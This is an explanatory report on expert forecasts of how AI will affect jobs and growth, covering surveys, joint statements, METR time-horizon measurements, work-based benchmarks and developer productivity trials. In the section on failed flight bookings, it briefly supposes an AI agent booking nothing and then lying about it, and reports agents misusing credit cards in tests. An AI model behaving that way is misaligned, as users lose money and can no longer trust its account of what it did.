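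Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. People willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may have unusual views about it, though it is hard to say in which direction. The superforecasters' results are somewhat reassuring, because 38 of the 54 invited took part and their forecasts were close to the economists'.

The answers are also getting old. The survey closed more than eight months before METR published its evidence of faster progress at Anthropic, and AI may already have passed some of the scenarios' software thresholds. But the economists' forecasts suggest that news of faster progress alone would not change their outlook much. Weighting their median forecasts for 2050 participation by the probability of each scenario gives an average of 57.6%. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, and reducing the other two in proportion, lowers the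 average to 56.5%. For a larger change, economists would have to revise their view of how rapid AI progress affects work, which they might do after seeing more of it.

### Other surveys

Earlier surveys asked less precise questions or asked only about the technology. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. That estimate predates most of the progress described here and concerns capability, not employment. In 2025 the Clark Center, which regularly polls leading economists, asked them whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. Karger and colleagues report that most of the economists agreed on the direction of AI's effect on productivity but were unsure of its size.

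The closest thing to a successor is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers every month for three years. In February 2026, its members took a shorter version of the Karger survey. The two projects share several researchers, so they are not fully independent. But the panel helps with the problem of who answered, since 30 of its original 68 economists came from the world's top 50 economics institutions.

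The panel's economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice the 10% in the main survey, but their economic forecasts were almost the same. They expected growth of 2.5% in 2030 and participation of 60% in 2050, or 55% if progress is rapid.

Karger and colleagues suggest that the higher probability may mean experts are coming to expect faster progress. A simpler explanation is that the two surveys had different respondents. The June 2025 expert panel had already given rapid progress an average probability of 22.3%, although it answered a slightly different question.

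The 51 computer scientists on the panel expected much larger effects than the economists. Their median forecasts, assuming rapid progress, were 5% annual growth by 2030 and 50% participation in 2050, and a quarter of them expected participation of 30% or less. They are experts in the technology, not in labour markets, which is a reason to give their forecasts less weight than the economists'. But economists have only studied technologies that left people with plenty of work to do, and the computer scientists may have a clearer idea of how different a machine that surpasses people at most tasks would be.

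## Claims that opposing camps have signed together

A statement signed by people with opposed forecasts shows which wording they can all accept. Unlike a survey, it doesn't record how likely each signatory thinks the described events are.

People on both sides of the argument over *AI 2027* wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in the magazine Asterisk that November. Its six authors are Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect slow change; Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*; and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together. At a two-day workshop in July, Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini had looked for near-term predictions on which the camps strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none.

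Both sides kept their long-term forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained in their guide to AI as Normal Technology why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

### Normal until strong AGI

Both sides agree that AI will behave as a normal technology until "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) arrives. They use the term for AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do at a computer, including learning and adapting, but faster and more cheaply. They expect that, until then, people who lose a task to AI will move on to another, and companies will hand over work gradually. They also expect AI research to speed up only moderately, because the parts that AI can't do will slow down the rest.

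How much each side concedes here depends on how long "until then" lasts. When the essay came out, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. An accountant who was 25 when the essay came out would be between 30 and 35 at the end of the normal period under the first three forecasts, and at least 75 under Narayanan and Kapoor's. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, add in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it matches the best people at most jobs well before it matches them at nearly all.

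The two sides also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade. It could learn new tasks at least as well as people, so it could also take the new jobs that automation creates. This forecast is conditional, and the two sides disagree about whether the condition will be met. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a laboratory to reach strong AGI by making language models larger. They think it would require feedback from real-world use, which would limit the pace of progress. *AI 2027* predicts that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within the decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI automates AI research.

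Narayanan and Kapoor take a risk by signing this claim, because they accept that such an arrival would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. But the condition includes deployment, so it would not be met if an AI company had strong AGI in its laboratory in 2031 and hospitals and insurers took another fifteen years to adopt it. The camps would still be arguing about diffusion. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six claims by Narayanan and Kapoor, the first of which is that advanced AI will diffuse slowly.

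### Full marks and failed flight bookings

The Asterisk essay says that most existing benchmarks will probably "saturate" in the next few years, meaning that AI will match or beat human experts on everything they test. It adds that by 2027 or 2028 a single system might do this on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Those benchmarks include SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The claim about 2027 or 2028 is only that this is possible, so a sceptic could sign it without expecting it to come true.

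They disagree about what saturation would show. Narayanan and Kapoor think these benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning the scores are a bad measure of the ability people take them to represent. In their view, AI could fix the bugs in SWE-bench better than any person and still be unable to start replacing software engineers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that the gap between scores and usefulness is important, but disagree about its size. They treat some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own development.

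Researchers can measure the gap by giving AI a whole project outside the laboratory. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an AI agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store (*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*). The agent made two errors, one of which a person had to fix. A single app is not enough to estimate a success rate, and either camp could cite the result because the agent did nearly all the work but still needed help.

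All the essay's authors also accept that AI might still fail at simple errands at the end of 2029. Their example is booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient time but won't book London by accident. An AI system could do well on average and still occasionally fail in a way no travel agent would, for example by getting lost on the website, booking nothing and then lying about it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2026) found AI agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tests.

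They wrote that none of them would be "that surprised" by such failures, which someone could say whether they put the chance of continued failure at 20% or 80%. According to a more informative footnote, the *AI 2027* team thinks developers will fix these flaws plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

Both sides also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that people would still be doing most jobs early that year. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely", even though its median forecasts had moved later by two to four years since April 2025. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for automated coding to earlier dates, so some of the team might no longer sign the statement about 2029.

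### At least as important as the internet

The last shared forecast is that AI will matter at least as much as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe AI as "normal" technology, think it could eventually automate most mental tasks, as the Industrial Revolution led machines to take over most physical ones. They think people would still have plenty to do in controlling AI and deciding how to use it. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will very quickly go from being as important as the internet to being more important than any earlier technology. Even an effect the size of the internet's could bring heavy job losses in particular occupations, since online booking helped eliminate most travel agents' jobs.

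Forecasts that both camps share are of little use for deciding which camp is right. The rule for updating on evidence shows why:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if camp A is right ÷ chance of the evidence if camp B is right)

Suppose both camps give an 80% chance that benchmarks will saturate by 2028. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so saturation would leave the odds unchanged. Now suppose the *AI 2027* camp gives a 50% chance that AI will book flights as reliably as a travel agent by 2030, and the other camp gives 10%. If AI did so by then, the odds in favour of the *AI 2027* camp would rise fivefold. These percentages are invented, but the footnote on reliability suggests that the *AI 2027* camp does consider such reliability more likely than the other camp does. The people who signed the essay also agree on several safety and policy proposals, and they say they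 are working together on measures that would show sooner which of their two predicted futures is happening.

### "We Must Act Now"

A much larger group signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a four-sentence statement released on 13 July. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and the total was approaching 2,000 two days later, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories range from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, and include Jason Furman. Silicon Canals notes that staff of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including Jack Clark, signed as individuals.

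The signatories hedged every forecast. They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They added that it "could" displace jobs on a large scale and bring major gains in living standards.

Suppose one economist gives a 30% chance that AI becomes radically more powerful by 2036 and, if it does, a 20% chance that it transforms the economy on that scale. The chance of both is then 6%. For a colleague who gives 90% and 80%, it is 72%. Both can sign the same statement, and so could a typical economist from Karger and colleagues' survey, who gave rapid AI progress about a one-in-seven chance.

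Some signatories made stronger claims than others. Korinek said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, to electricity and to computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, called a drastic transformation "highly plausible", Newsday reports. Cunningham compared forecasting AI's effects to driving in fog.

The signatories commit themselves more firmly to a view about policy than to any forecast. In the statement's final sentence they write, without a "may" or "could", that economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to understand the economics of very powerful AI, and to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". A 6% chance of upheaval could justify this, as a small chance of fire justifies insurance, if acting early has few downsides.

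### Why earlier sceptics signed

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, both signed, according to a New York Times report quoted in Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*. The report described them as prominent AI sceptics. Brynjolfsson told the newspaper that there had been "a notable change in the profession". David Autor, who doubts that AI will eliminate most office jobs, also appears to have signed. MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that the centre's co-directors signed, and Autor is one of them.

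Acemoglu's signature is weak evidence that his forecast has changed. In comments quoted in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, he said that he could not have signed the first version and that he had helped revise it. He cared most about the ending, which calls for steering AI, something he had advocated "for over a decade". His other remarks are better evidence that his views have changed. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that recent advances have made Acemoglu more worried about disruption in the near term.

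Tyler Cowen, an economist known for free-market views, also shows how much depends on wording. In 2023 many AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Cowen wrote in *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong* that the statement was more likely to produce a backlash than agreement, and his first objection was to the word "extinction". He signed the 2026 statement, which doesn't mention extinction.

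### What the critics rejected

Several critics accepted most of the forecasts. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee (2026) wanted a stronger verb than "may", although he doubted that AI would transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030. In *This is something*, Henderson agreed with everything except the final call to action. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution said on a Cato Institute podcast that he sees AI as one of the defining technologies of the age, comparable to the steam engine.

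All three objected to the word "steer". McAfee, a longtime collaborator of Brynjolfsson's, argued that existing institutions might cope and that some interventions would be mistakes. He rewrote the ending to call for the ability to respond quickly. Cochrane wanted economists to identify a market failure before proposing to correct one, and warned that governments usually steer a technology by slowing it down to protect some people's current incomes.

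Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, doubts that anyone can steer AI towards helping workers rather than replacing them, because inventors don't know in advance which their inventions will do. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists within a few years, but their hiring and pay rose. Smith also noted that employment rates for young and middle-aged Americans were about the same as before ChatGPT, so doing nothing might be the best policy.

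That evidence counts against a jobs crisis in mid-2026, but we can infer little from it about 2030, since Korinek and colleagues expect even their extreme scenario to look much like the others until 2027. Cochrane's advice to react once problems appear works only if the effects arrive slowly enough for governments to respond, which is disputed. Acting early is also hard to evaluate, because the statement contains no policy whose drawbacks anyone could assess. Smith refused to sign partly because readers might later associate him with whatever proposals the organisers chose.

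Karpf, a political scientist, dismissed the text as so bland that no academic economist would disagree with it, and thought its force came from combining an urgent title with famous names. The charge of blandness is fair for the first two points, but the third was substantive enough to put off McAfee, Henderson, Cochrane and Smith.

### Reading a list of names

These critics refused to sign over policy, so the list of signatories is a poor guide to who expects the most from AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in April 2026 that AGI would be like ten industrial revolutions at ten times the speed. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare for AI's* reports that he did not sign.

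The number of signatures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people were asked. Brynjolfsson personally asked McAfee to sign, and a friend asked Smith. Both declined, which is public only because they wrote about it. Two hundred signatures from 250 invitations would suggest much broader agreement in the profession than 200 from 5,000. Karger and colleagues' survey had a low response rate, but readers know what it was.

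Organisers can also revise a text until the people they most want will sign it, as they did for Acemoglu, but each revision can make the shared claim weaker or vaguer. Survey respondents don't have to agree on a shared claim. A month before the statement, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Platformer reports that eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains.

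## Whether better test results mean better performance at paid work

Many forecasts of rapid automation rely on METR's graph of time horizons. The AI Futures Project has called the test behind it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. AI has improved very quickly on that test, which consists mostly of software tasks that a computer can mark. It has also improved quickly on tests built from paid work, but from a much lower starting point.

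### How METR measures a time horizon

METR works out a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no usable times, it estimates one.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks, and METR scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. With a logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.
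4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written like this:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that in 2025 METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 25 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time. Those two points imply that b is about 0.8, so success falls quite slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-5 would have about a one-in-four chance of completing a task that takes a person nine hours.

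The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they know little about the project when they start each task. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. A programmer who has maintained the same payroll system for years might finish a two-hour task on it in twenty minutes.

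### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. The test suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few failures on the longest ones.

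Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in the 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

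A horizon also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. In a March essay, Cotra guessed that models would pass 100 hours on METR's older kind of software task by the end of the year. The 27-hour result does not show that this guess was wrong, because it comes from new tasks that are harder.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, and a consistent error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change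 the doubling time too.

### From 27 hours to a working year

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed to get there from 27 hours is:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) ≈ 6.2

At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 22 months, until autumn 2028. At seven months per doubling, METR's average for 2019 to 2025, it would take about 43 months, until mid-2030.

An employer who wanted to stop checking the work would need a success rate far above 50%. The table below applies GPT-5's curve to a model with a 27-hour horizon. The figures are illustrative, and METR has not measured the horizons in the last two rows.

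| Success rate required | Horizon now | Months to 2,000 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Months to 2,000 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 22 | 43 |
| 80% | 4.9 hours | 31 | 61 |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 36 | 71 |
| 99% | 6 minutes | 52 | 100 |

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may be wider than this. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about an hour, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, while GPT-5's 80% horizon was nearly a fifth of its 50% horizon.

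An error in today's horizon would change these dates less than an error in the pace. If the true horizon were half as long, it would reach a working year one doubling later, a delay of 3.6 months on the fast trend. Switching from the fast trend to the slow one adds 21 months. METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on the starting year. In January it was 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

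*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written after the January update, predicts that the fast trend will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. The trend had not slowed by November, when time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year.

The trend may also have exaggerated past progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's scale counts both as a tenfold gain. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet an hour, so any trend that includes both models covers that easier range. Outside it, Fithian found that difficulty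 rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, as METR assumes, but nobody has data for tasks of 500 or 2,000 hours.

The 2,000-hour target is questionable because an accountant's year consists of hundreds of tax returns, reconciliations and phone calls, few of which take 27 hours. If length were the only obstacle, AI could already do most of them. The model may lack the unwritten knowledge of clients that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The ability to complete longer self-contained tasks doesn't provide that knowledge, though a firm could write more of it down.

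### Work that needs judgement

METR's November update also includes tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

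Models are improving at this work too. METR rated the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than the standard METR would need for its own use. According to Newsroom America, Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects that it will remain hard to establish trends on such tasks.

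METR's pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 illustrates the difficulty. Its five tasks included a race to train a small language model on a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments to rate (METR, 2026). METR can score the race by time, but it can only judge the model's ratings of the arguments by comparing them with those of people, who disagree with each other.

Developers can also train AI models directly on work that a computer can check, so progress on that work may not carry over to other kinds. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

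Even in programming, automatic marking overstates how much AI work is acceptable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the fixes that had passed SWE-bench's checks, because of poor quality or broken conventions. Maintainers also reject plenty of human code, so the fair comparison is with the rejection rate for people's fixes.

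OpenAI published figures from its own research staff in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

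Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses this data to argue that METR's graph badly misleads forecasters. Naam estimates each model's time horizon on METR's test at 80% success from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models, these estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon on real tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimate for the best models in September was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes.

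The gap is real, but measuring it at an 80% success rate makes it look larger. If OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's best figure. Naam also compares OpenAI's data with an extrapolation from another index, because METR had not measured those models at 80%.

One of the critics' objections that Naam lists is that some of the real tasks may be impossible. Suppose 15% of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers assign have no solution or lack necessary information. An agent would then have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR removes or repairs faulty tasks, so the models it tests don't face this problem. But real employers often assign faulty tasks, and a good employee asks what they meant.

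Critics have also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic has not released comparable data and had much of the evidence removed from METR's study of it.

### Tests built from paid work

The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists software, design, architecture, data analysis, games and video animation among the types of work. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200, Scale AI reports. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work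 is at least as good.

When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5% and GPT-5 scored 1.7%, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, about twice the score of the next best model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best result therefore rose from six successes on 240 projects to about 99 in thirteen months.

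The Center for AI Safety upgraded the software around the models for its July tests, which accounts for some of the rise in scores. Employers would benefit from that software too, so the upgrade is not a reason to discount the scores.

The index allows a rough check on METR's graph. If a model with a 27-hour horizon had the same curve as GPT-5, it would complete about two thirds of tasks lasting 11.5 hours. The best score on the index is 41%, and the next best models get half that. So METR's results overstate how well AI does on this broader range of work, but on this comparison the gap is much smaller than Naam's.

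OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, covers more office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported a rate of 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

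GPT-5.2 did much worse on the Remote Labor Index, where it scored 2.5%. Both tests compare AI with a paid professional, so the difference must come mainly from the type of work. A typical GDPval task is to produce a document, spreadsheet or set of slides from supplied files. Language models are good at this, and a legal brief with one weak paragraph can still beat the expert's. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index may require a working game or an animated video, made with several programs over several days. A client won't accept an animation that stops halfway, or building plans that don't match the elevations, however good the rest is.

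A GDPval score also doesn't show how bad the AI's work was in the comparisons it lost. If an accountant's clerk produced better reports than a colleague 83% of the time but invented figures in some of the others, the firm would still have to check every report. The Remote Labor Index, on the other hand, may understate how well AI would do office work, because it includes tasks such as video animation that most office workers never do.

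Neither test covers a whole job. Scale AI chose freelance projects because they are self-contained, with a clear brief, price and deliverable. These are, in Garicano's terms, the tasks easiest to split off from a job, and someone has already split them off.

Two other tests from November give lower scores than GDPval. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's tasks are better evidence of how models perform at research than at work such as payroll.

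The best model scores 12% on *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). Kan and colleagues argue that tests should focus on the fields where AI will earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and they leave out government, real estate and insurance. A score of 12% on the hardest work in the chosen fields is compatible with 83% on ordinary documents. A single percentage quoted as the share of work AI can do therefore mostly reflects which tasks the testers chose.

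### Failures on easy questions

Time horizons rest on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, as they are for people. But models that can prove theorems still sometimes miscount coffee mugs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without expertise. The questions come in sets of four, an original and three close variants.

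The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8%. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

Small error rates matter because work has many steps. An AI system that gets each step of a 20-step insurance claim right 97% of the time will get the whole claim right only 54% of the time, if its errors are independent and nobody catches them. Checking only the difficult claims would not catch all of these errors, because the system may also fail on claims that look easy.

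The exam understates how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and a failure would look absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model that misreads neon signs may still be reliable with contracts, but less so with scanned invoices.

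AI agents can also catch some of their own mistakes. A programming agent can run a program it has broken, see the error and try again, whereas the exam allows no tools. The Remote Labor Index also gives more recent evidence on reliability than Rabanser and colleagues' tests. An agent has to get through every step of a long project to succeed, and the best score on the index has risen sixteenfold.

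Most workers who use AI today read its drafts, correct them and ask again, rather than handing it a whole project. Nearly all of these tests leave out the worker, so they may understate how much AI helps at work, and they also omit the cost of the worker's time.

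## How much AI speeds up software engineering and other office work

Researchers who time people working with AI measure steps that benchmarks leave out, such as writing instructions, waiting for an answer and correcting it. They have studied software developers most closely, but developers are now so reluctant to work without AI that the best experimental design no longer works well.

### METR's 2025 trial

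Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, timed 16 experienced developers between February and June 2025. The developers worked on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial had four steps:

1. Each developer listed real repairs and improvements for their project, splitting up anything they expected to take more than two hours.
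2. They predicted how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on that task.
4. They did the work, made any changes a reviewer asked for, and reported how long it all took.

Developers had to define the tasks before the draw. Earlier experiments often counted lines of code or finished changes, but AI can increase both without getting more work done, for instance by writing a longer version of the same function.

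Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer on those where they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted even larger cuts, of 39% and 38%.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. Their predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so they couldn't directly see how AI had changed the time a task took. This is the main reason to distrust workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

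Becker and colleagues found some evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and AI lacked the unwritten knowledge the developers had built up. The developers accepted less than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues said AI might still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

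The 19% slowdown can't be applied to today's tools, because most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and the best models' time horizons have since grown from about an hour to as much as 27 hours. The finding that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed has held up better, though it comes from the same 16 people.

### Why METR could not repeat it

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February (METR, 2026). A minus sign in the table means tasks took less time with AI.

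| | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR's page describes the second result as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. Both new estimates are speedups, but both intervals include zero.

METR called the data unreliable, mainly because developers avoided the half of the trial in which they couldn't use AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

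Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of the first eight tasks and nine hours on each of the last two, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 74. If the developer keeps the last two tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 10% instead of 26%.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), adjusted for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions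 chosen to lean towards large gains.

### What workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can increase more than value because some of the faster work matters little. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

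Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

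InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. METR's respondents, by contrast, thought their gains had grown over roughly the same period. The tools did not get worse, so the fall may reflect different respondents or more realistic expectations. Engineering leaders in the survey also said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, so a developer's estimate of time saved may leave out time that others lose.

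### What company records show

Companies can measure developers' output without surveying them, usually by counting pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues review before merging it into the shared code.

Earlier AI tools, which mostly completed lines of code as people typed, made developers moderately more productive. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with AI tools completed 26% more tasks.

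The most detailed evidence on the newer agents comes from Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied engineers there who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January 2026. It estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools, based on their past output and that of colleagues who never used either one. Over nearly four months, the adopters merged 24% more than that estimate (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be chance. Microsoft's engineers already had other AI tools, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from those.

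Engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so the comparison could still be biased. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues reran the analysis with a false start date in October 2025, they found almost no effect, which is reassuring. They also found that engineers merged 50% more in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they used none. That figure is less convincing, since an engineer who used no agent in a given week may have been on holiday. All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

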